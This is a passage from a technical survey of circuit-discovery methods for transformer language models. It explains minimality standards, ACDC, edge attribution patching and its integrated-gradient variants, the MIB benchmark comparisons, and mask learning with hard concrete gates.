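| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular part breaks it | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

Removing any single part from the circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ changes its output, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not, because they cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues' example of a quasi-minimal circuit consists of the first five parts and is also locally minimal, since removing any one of them changes the output.

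Stronger standards generally take more work to reach. The table below shows how many times a search may have to test a circuit's faithfulness, for $n$ parts and for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small.

| Search | Tests | For GPT-2 Small | Standard reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | 15 | quasi-minimal |
| One pass over all parts | $n$ | 32,491 | at least one quasi-minimal circuit along the way |
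| Repeated passes until nothing changes | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | 528 million | locally minimal |

The binary search puts the parts in a fixed order and removes the first half. It then removes more parts if the remaining circuit is still faithful, and fewer if it isn't. It stops when it finds a part whose removal makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

A single pass ends with a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one that lacked some part $p$. When the search tested $p$, the remaining parts included that smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they were faithful and the search would have removed $p$.

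Real circuits often violate monotonicity. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit for indirect-object identification matched the full model more closely than the one with backup and negative heads added. Hadad and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. A network outputs $v_1-v_2+v_3$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ both compute $\max(0,x)$ and $v_3$ passes on $x$. Under interchange ablation, components outside the circuit take their values from another input. The circuit containing only $v_3$ is faithful because $v_1$ and $v_2$ still have equal values and cancel. Adding $v_1$ to the circuit restores its value from the original input while $v_2$ keeps its value from the other input, so they no longer cancel and the output is wrong.

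Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under a stricter test, which requires the circuit to match the model on a range of inputs, whatever values the missing parts take from inputs in that range or a wider one. Adding a part to the circuit then only sets that part to a value the test already covered. The proof also assumes that any mixture of activations from different inputs could arise from a single input. This is a strong assumption, and it fails in the example above, where no input gives $v_1$ and $v_2$ different values.

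Where monotonicity holds, researchers can also find the smallest circuit indirectly, using blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal breaks the full model, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. The smallest collection of parts that does this, called a minimum hitting set, is a smallest faithful circuit. In the model that needs either A or both B and C, the smallest blocking sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. A belongs to both, so A alone is the smallest faithful circuit. If a researcher has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of the minimum hitting set for those is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

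### Circuits with proofs

Most searches test faithfulness on a sample of inputs, and a slightly different input could break the match. Hadad and colleagues instead require a proof that

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal{Z},$$

where $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every small variation of a few given inputs. They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and pass it to a verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. The greedy search then removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the two outputs stay within $\delta$ of each other.

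They tested this on small vision models. Each circuit had to explain the model's output on three images, and every removed part was set to zero. The table compares these circuits with those found by the same search using only the three images.

| Task | Parts in the model | Size, tested on samples | Share robust | Size, with proof | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
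| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average, but more than half of its circuits failed somewhere in the surrounding range. The proved circuits are all robust by construction, and they had at most about three more parts on average. But the ranges are narrow. When Hadad and colleagues allowed variations five times as large on the digits, the proved circuits grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

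A second experiment kept the images fixed and let the missing parts take any values they could have on nearby inputs. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within the tolerance. Circuits with a proof were about the same size, and slightly smaller for the digits. A third experiment, on 50 single digits, used the hitting-set method to compute lower bounds on circuit size from blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some greedy circuits were exactly the size of their lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed the same test.

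Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are still difficult to verify. Their largest example has 72 parts, far fewer than a graph with tens of thousands of edges.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that does work for GPT-2 Small, but it concerns the choice of prompts. They run an ordinary search many times, each time deleting every example from the dataset with probability $p$. If more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include an edge, they certify it as in the circuit, and if more than $\tau$ exclude it, they certify it as out. They leave undecided edges out of the final circuit. With high confidence, the verdict on a certified edge survives any

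$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all the edited examples and so gives the same result as before. The edits can therefore shift an edge's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$, and a share above $\tau$ remains a majority. For $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, the guarantee covers five edits, but each run sees only about a tenth of the data.

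Because this method drops unstable edges, the circuit's final size depends partly on how consistently the search selects each edge. On three language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Evidently, the search had selected many edges in the ordinary circuits only because of the particular sample. But the certificate covers only which edges the search selects, not whether the circuit is faithful, so if the search has a systematic error, the method could certify the wrong circuit.

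### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and therefore $2^{32{,}491}$ possible circuits, too many to search exhaustively. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether a cleverer algorithm could always avoid an exhaustive search. They studied MLPs, treating each neuron as a possible part of a circuit. The basic task is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input when all other neurons are set to zero.

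They proved this task NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the task belongs to a class that is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out counterexamples among all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap in difficulty helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset can fail on other inputs.

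Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a slightly larger circuit either, whether that means within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Finding a small group of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete.

A quasi-minimal circuit, by contrast, is easy to find, but it can contain many superfluous parts. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that ACDC, which runs in a reasonable time, is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

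These results describe the worst case, and they require the circuit's output to equal the model's exactly, whereas researchers accept small differences. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this, and at least one comparison shows that a practical search can stop far from the smallest circuit. On an indirect-object dataset with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues' method found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that matched the faithfulness and task performance of an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The size of a circuit found by a practical search is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest equally faithful circuit.

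## Greedy removal and gradient-based scores

No efficient algorithm is known for finding the smallest circuit, so practical methods evaluate edges individually. ACDC removes each edge in turn and measures how the output changes. Gradient-based methods use less compute. They estimate the effect of removing each edge, for all edges at once, from gradients, the derivatives of the output measure with respect to the model's activations.

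### ACDC step by step

ACDC needs a computational graph $G$, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$. Conmy and colleagues define the algorithm as follows:

1. Start with a candidate circuit $H$ equal to the full graph $G$.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed it.
3. Take the next node $v$ in this order and go through its incoming edges one by one.
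4. For each edge from a node $w$ to $v$, let $H_{\text{new}}$ be $H$ without that edge. Run $H_{\text{new}}$ on the clean prompts, with corrupted activations on every edge removed so far.
5. If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$, remove the edge for good by setting $H$ to $H_{\text{new}}$. Otherwise keep it.
6. After the last node, return $H$.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.10. Removing one edge raises this to 0.13, an increase of 0.03, so ACDC removes the edge and 0.13 becomes the new baseline. Removing the next edge would raise the divergence to 0.20, an increase of 0.07, so ACDC keeps that edge. Working backwards from the output also lets ACDC remove the incoming edges of any node that has lost all its outgoing edges, since nothing that enters such a node can affect the output.

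In the best-known result, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small for the greater-than task. All 68 belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. This run measured performance by the task's probability difference instead of KL divergence. Across a range of thresholds, ACDC separated the circuit's edges from the others with a score of 0.853 using KL divergence but only 0.461 using probability difference, slightly worse than guessing, so the 68-edge circuit is a favourable case for probability difference.

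The threshold affects which kinds of component ACDC finds. On the indirect-object task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the hand-made circuit. It included no negative name movers, the heads that lower the correct name's score. A threshold of 0.00398 gave a circuit of 443 edges that did include them, along with several heads that aren't in the hand-made circuit. When ACDC searched for a high logit difference, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold.

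Conmy and colleagues also tried requiring the circuit to match the full model's logit difference, but this made the search unstable. Within one run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Removing a helpful edge brings the circuit closer to the model if its logit difference is above the model's, but further away if it is below. Whether ACDC keeps an edge therefore depends heavily on when it tests that edge.

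The order in which ACDC tests edges affects its results even with KL divergence. By default, it tests edges from later layers before those from earlier layers and, within a layer, starts with the highest-numbered head. On the task of continuing repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results by starting with the lowest-numbered head. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so ACDC's results depend partly on something other than the model's mechanism.

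One reason for this dependence is redundancy. For example, an OR gate outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1, and a network can compute it as $\min(x+y,\,1)$. If both inputs are 1, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer with such a gate.

ACDC runs the model over all the prompts once for each edge, which means 32,491 runs for GPT-2 Small. Some searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. Because ACDC tests each edge only once, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe the computation required as exponential in the number of nodes. Quadratic growth is still a serious obstacle for CodeLlama-13B, which has nearly four million edges and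 takes much longer to run.

### From head importance to edge attribution

Gradient-based scores for model components are older than ACDC. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know which attention heads a model could lose. They imagined multiplying each head's output by a factor, normally 1, and took the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that factor as the head's importance. Conmy and colleagues adapted this head importance score to corrupted prompts and to any component $C$:

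$$I_C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i)-C(x_i')\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are a clean prompt and its corrupted version, and $F$ is the metric. The first factor is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, and the second is the metric's sensitivity to that output. When both methods used the task's own metric, head importance recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC for indirect objects (0.836 against 0.589) and greater-than (0.706 against 0.461), but worse for docstrings (0.821 against 0.972).

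Syed and colleagues applied the same idea to edges, building on Neel Nanda's attribution patching. Let $e$ be the activation on an edge and $L$ the metric. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one changes $L$ by an amount that a first-order Taylor expansion approximates:

$$L(e_{\text{corr}})-L(e_{\text{clean}})\approx(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

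The estimate is the change in activation times the gradient. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes this score for every edge, averages it over the prompts and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

The method is fast because a node's input is a sum. If node $u$ sends $z_u$ to node $v$, a small change in $z_u$ on that edge has the same effect as an equal change in $v$'s total input. All edges into the same input therefore share one gradient, $\nabla_v L$, and the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is $(z_u'-z_u)^{\top}\nabla_v L$. GPT-2 Small has 445 inputs: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLP layers and one at the output. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each of the 32,491 edges then needs only a dot product.

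EAP can't use the KL divergence from the full model as its metric, because every edge would score zero. At the unaltered model, the two output distributions are equal, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Since the divergence is smooth, its gradient there is also zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics such as logit difference, whose gradients are generally not zero there.

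Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks. EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better on two of the three, even though its estimates were inaccurate, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the other. On the docstring task, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching single edges, and the fitted line suggested that they were about twice as large as they should be. A method with poor estimates can still find many of the right edges, as long as it puts the important ones near the top of the ranking. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had selected improved recovery further. Syed and colleagues caution that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, which limits what these comparisons can show.

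### Saturation and integrated gradients

EAP gives inaccurate scores when the slope at the clean activation is not typical of the slopes along the path to the corrupted activation. For example, the function $f(z)=\min(z,1)$ has slope 1 up to $z=1$ and is flat afterwards.

| Clean $z$ | Corrupted $z'$ | True change in $f$ | Estimate from the clean gradient | Estimate from five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
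| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +0.8 |

In the first row, the clean value lies on the flat, saturated part of the function. The gradient there is zero, so the estimate misses the whole effect. In the second row, the clean value lies on the slope, and the estimate extends that slope far beyond the point where the function levels off. Syed and colleagues found a similar curve when they moved one badly overestimated docstring edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted activation.

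Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to score a network's inputs. The method averages the gradient along the straight line between the two values and multiplies the average by the change. In the first row, the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by the change of −3 gives exactly −1. The last column of the table uses only five evenly spaced points, so it is less exact.

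Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this method with EAP. Their version, EAP-IG, gives the edge from $u$ to $v$ the score

$$(z_u'-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(x'+\frac km(x-x')\Big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are now the token vectors of the two prompts. The model runs on $m$ blends of the two inputs, and five were enough. The blending also makes KL divergence usable, since the gradient is zero only at the last point, where the input is the clean prompt. Because the method blends the inputs and not the edge's own activation, the score of an edge inside the model remains an approximation. A variant blends the activations instead, but its cost also grows with the number of layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching.

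Blending all inputs at once also helps with OR gates, which can be written as $\min(x+y,1)$. This function is flat at $x=y=1$, so the plain gradient scores both inputs zero, and head importance missed both in Conmy and colleagues' toy model. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half, so each input gets a score of one half. Exact patching of single edges cannot reveal either input, because the other stays intact and keeps the output at 1.

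Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. The results varied considerably:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Indirect objects | With logit difference, exact patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, but both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6. |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Exact patching was ahead up to 500 edges, but all methods exceeded 0.8. |
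| Greater-than | EAP-IG was ahead of EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits. |
| Capital to country | EAP-IG was ahead of EAP by at least 0.2 at all sizes. |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. |
| Category names ("diamonds, and other" gems) | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful and EAP about half as faithful. |

EAP failed on subject-verb agreement because it gave a low score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential for the task and which the other methods ranked highly. It also selected many heads without selecting any edges into them. Such heads receive only corrupted input and contribute nothing, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov removed them, which left EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty.

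EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its scores also correlated more closely with the true patching effects, at above 0.8 on every task. However, its total error was not reliably lower, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately.

These experiments also cast doubt on judging a circuit by its overlap with another. The circuits for capitals and category names had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit only 0.2 on the category task. The same overlap can therefore correspond to very different faithfulness scores, depending on which nodes the circuits share.

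### Changing the backward pass

Integrated gradients runs an ordinary backward pass at several points, while two later methods run only one but change how it handles certain operations. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its parts layer by layer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces gradient interaction modifications (GIM), which are meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together.

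| Operation | Ordinary gradient | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | includes the change in scale | holds the scale constant | holds the scale constant |
| Attention weights | follows the softmax | holds the weights constant | follows a flattened softmax |
| MLP nonlinearity | uses the local slope | uses output divided by input | uses the local slope |
| Products of two activations | counts both effects in full | halves them at MLP gates | halves them at MLP gates and in attention |

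GPT-2's MLP layers use the nonlinearity $\mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $x=-0.75$, the output is −0.17 but the slope is almost zero. An ordinary gradient predicts that moving the input to 0 would leave the output unchanged, but it would rise by 0.17. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ constant at 0.227 and predicts a rise of $0.75\times0.227=0.17$. This prediction is exact because the new input is 0. For other new inputs it is only approximate.

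Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP, though both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps partly because RelP holds the attention weights constant. This prevents scores from flowing back through queries and keys, which is how S-inhibition heads influence name movers and how previous-token heads influence induction heads. RelP also requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

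GIM keeps the path through queries and keys but changes the softmax. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.49 to each of two positions with value 1, and 0.02 to a third position with value 0. Lowering the first position's attention score mostly shifts weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output hardly changes. The gradient for the first score is proportional to the product of the first and third weights, which is about 0.01. GIM recomputes the weights at a temperature of 2, which flattens them to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09 and raises that product to about 0.04. This brings the estimate closer to the effect of lowering both scores at once.

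GIM's halving rule corrects double counting. If a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$, their product is $20x^2$, which falls by 180 when $x$ goes from 3 to 0. The gradient at $x=3$ is 120, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 360, twice the true effect, so halving gives the exact answer here. But a real component may contribute much more to the query than to the key, and Edin and colleagues concede that the correction is then too coarse.

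They tested the importance of each change on the less compute-intensive problem of finding which input tokens matter to a model's answer. Removing the softmax change usually did the least harm. For yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2 2B, one measure of faithfulness fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without it, but to 0.37 without the fixed normalisation scale and to 0.09 without the halving rule. At least on this problem, most of GIM's benefit therefore seems to come from the two corrections adopted from earlier work.

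### The MIB benchmark

By 2025, researchers had tested these methods on different tasks with different measures, so Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare them under the same conditions. Its circuit track uses the language models GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC test. GPT-2 Small is capable enough only for the first task. MIB fixes the corrupted version of every prompt and keeps one test set private. For indirect objects, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

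The baselines include exact patching of edges, EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and attribution patching of whole nodes with and without integrated gradients. They also include information flow routes, which use no interventions and keep an edge if the vector a node writes closely resembles the vector the next node reads, and uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask over the edges. ACDC is not among the baselines. The table shows the circuit-model distance (CMD), which averages a circuit's deviation from the full model over many sizes, so lower is better. A dash means that the method took too much time or memory.

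| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC (easy), Gemma | ARC (hard), Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
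| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average over CMD and the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which rewards a high logit difference. Exact patching was the best method for GPT-2 Small but did poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer prompts because it is slow. They also point out that exact patching shares a weakness with the gradient methods. Both measure each edge alone, but the combined effect of several edges can be quite different.

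The node methods' poor CMD scores are partly due to how MIB measures circuit size, which counts all of a kept node's outgoing edges. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first block has 409 of these edges: one to the MLP layer in its own block, 37 to each of the 11 later blocks and one to the output. That is 1.3% of the graph's edges, so this head alone exceeds the four smallest circuit sizes that MIB tests, from 0.1% to 1%. An edge method could keep the same head with two or three edges.

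Node methods did better on some tasks when measured by CPR. In Llama-3.1 8B, node attribution with integrated gradients scored 1.87 on the colour questions, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Circuits for CPR keep the parts with the highest scores, while circuits for CMD keep those with the largest absolute scores, including parts that strongly oppose the right answer. Edin and colleagues object that CMD can therefore penalise a method for correctly identifying harmful parts. Their method, GIM, averaged 2.13 on CPR, against 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.93 for EAP, but was only comparable to EAP-IG on CMD. They suggest that GIM's main advantage is in telling helpful edges from harmful ones.

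### Combining methods

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The highest CPR scores came from an ensemble, which Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They combined scores in three ways:

- The parallel ensemble averages the scores of EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Averaging worked better than taking the highest or lowest score for each edge.
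- The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method of learning a mask over the edges.
- The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of all four methods.

On three combinations of model and task, the hybrid had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG with blended inputs, and both had a CMD of 0.03. The parallel ensemble also averaged 1.59 on CPR, because its gain on indirect objects was offset by a fall from 1.15 to 0.79 on the colour questions. Mondorf and colleagues chose the settings for edge pruning by searching for a high CPR and a low CMD on validation data, which gave the sequential and hybrid ensembles some advantage on those measures. In Edin and colleagues' comparison on the same three combinations, GIM, which modifies a single backward pass, averaged 2.24 on CPR, while the hybrid, which combines four methods,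 averaged 1.78.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They recomputed the scores on resampled sets of prompts and discarded edges whose scores had inconsistent signs. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and used integer programming to choose edges jointly. Their CMD results were within 0.01 of EAP-IG with blended inputs in eight of nine columns and much worse in the ninth, colour questions in Llama (0.45 against 0.14), although Arad and colleagues single them out as especially strong. On some tasks, EAP-IG's CMD was already close to zero, which left little room for improvement.

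Combining methods can also save time. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, use EAP to discard the least promising edges and then run edge pruning on the rest. They tested this on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, with circuits that leave out about 94% of the edges:

| Method | Time | KL divergence | Logit difference |
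|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 seconds | not reported | 3.13 |
| Edge pruning | 2,921 seconds | 0.190 | 3.48 |
| EAP, then edge pruning | 1,579 seconds | 0.188 | 3.42 |

The combination took 46% less time than edge pruning alone and matched the full model about as well. It also kept four S-inhibition heads, whereas EAP alone lost some of them when producing a small circuit. These heads work together, so each can have a low score on its own. An edge that EAP discards in the first stage cannot return in the second, so Gu and colleagues set the first threshold very low. They did not optimise that threshold, and they have not tested the method on other tasks or larger models, where the time saved would matter most.

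## Learned masks

ACDC and the gradient methods evaluate edges one at a time, while mask learning adjusts them all together. It gives every node or edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep, runs the model with these numbers applied, and uses gradient descent to find values that preserve the output while keeping few nodes or edges. The model's weights stay frozen.

### Subnetwork probing

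The method grew out of work on probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations to find out whether the model represents some property, such as each word's part of speech. But the classifier may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, therefore proposed a probe that works mainly by removing weights. They froze the weights of BERT, an older language model from Google, and used masks to search for a subset that could do the task with all other weights set to zero. BERT does not output grammatical labels, so they still had to train a classification layer on top.

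A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on a copy with random weights. Cao and colleagues compared masks on neurons with an ordinary classifier that had one hidden layer:

| Task | Masks, trained BERT | Masks, random BERT | Classifier, trained BERT | Classifier, random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 71.5 | 90.3 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | 86.9 | 39.8 | 76.7 | 42.8 |
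| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 30.8 | 84.8 | 53.3 |

The masks did better on trained BERT than on random BERT in all three tasks, but the difference was clear only in recognising names. A score of 71.5 from a random network is a warning for circuit discovery, because it means that choosing what to delete, with a little help from a trained output layer, can create an ability the network never had.

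The masks also indicated which layers BERT uses for each task. The weights kept for parts of speech were mostly in lower layers than those kept for sentence structure, which were lower than those kept for names. With a random encoder, the kept weights were spread evenly over the layers.

Conmy and colleagues later compared ACDC with two older methods, including subnetwork probing. Bhaskar and colleagues left subnetwork probing out of their experiments because it had done much worse in that comparison. This is a weak reason, since Conmy and colleagues converted node scores into edges in a way that Miller and colleagues consider unfair to the older methods.

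### Blending two activations

To find circuits, researchers replace a missing part with its corrupted activation and not with zero. Let $y_j$ be the output of node $j$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. With a mask $z_{ji}$ on the edge from $j$ to $i$, node $i$ receives

$$h_i=\sum_j\big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big).$$

A mask value of 1 keeps the edge, and a value of 0 applies ordinary interchange ablation. An intermediate value such as 0.7 passes on a mixture of the original and replacement activations. This mixture doesn't correspond to any circuit, but it gives gradient descent a continuous path between keeping an edge and removing it.

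The derivative of a loss $L$ with respect to one mask is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ji}}=(y_j-\tilde y_j)^{\top}\,\nabla_{h_i}L.$$

Apart from its sign, this is the score that edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge. EAP computes it once, on the intact model, while mask learning recomputes it at every step with the other edges' masks at their current values, so the estimate can change as the circuit shrinks. KL divergence also becomes usable as the loss once some masks are below 1, because its gradient is then generally no longer zero.

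In the earlier OR gate example, $\min(x+y,\,1)$, $x$ and $y$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. With both masks at 1, the derivative with respect to each mask is zero, so EAP would discard both edges. Mask learning lowers the two masks until their sum reaches 1. Lowering either mask further would reduce the output, which the loss penalizes.

In this example, masks of 1 and 0 give the right output, but so do masks of 0.5 and 0.5. If the size penalty is the sum of the masks, it is the same for both solutions. Rounding the second solution would either keep an unnecessary edge or remove both edges and break the circuit. A penalty on the number of masks above zero would be lower for the first solution, but that number changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

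### The hard concrete gate

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) solved this problem to shrink networks while training their weights, rather than to find circuits. It made each mask a random variable that often equals exactly 0 or exactly 1, and penalised the probability that the mask is above zero. This probability changes smoothly, unlike the number of nonzero masks.

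Each gate has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$. At every training step, the program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar s=s\,(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\bar s)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. The first formula gives a number strictly between 0 and 1, and a temperature $\beta$ below 1 pushes it towards the ends. The second stretches the range to run from $\gamma=-0.1$ to $\zeta=1.1$. The third cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1, so all the values below 0 become exactly 0 and all those above 1 become exactly 1.

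The gate is open, at least partly, if $\bar s>0$, which means $s>-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides turns this into

$$\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}>\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}.$$

The quantity $\log u-\log(1-u)$ follows the logistic distribution, so it exceeds any value $t$ with probability $\sigma(-t)$. Therefore

$$P(z>0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

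With the usual temperature of $\beta=2/3$ and $\log\alpha=0$, this is $\sigma\big(\tfrac23\log 11\big)\approx0.83$. The same calculation at the upper end gives the probability that the gate is fully open.

| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The sum of $P(z>0)$ over all gates is the expected number of open gates, and gradient descent can reduce it directly. In the example with two redundant edges, the penalty for two gates that are both usually half open is now almost twice the penalty for one open and one closed gate.

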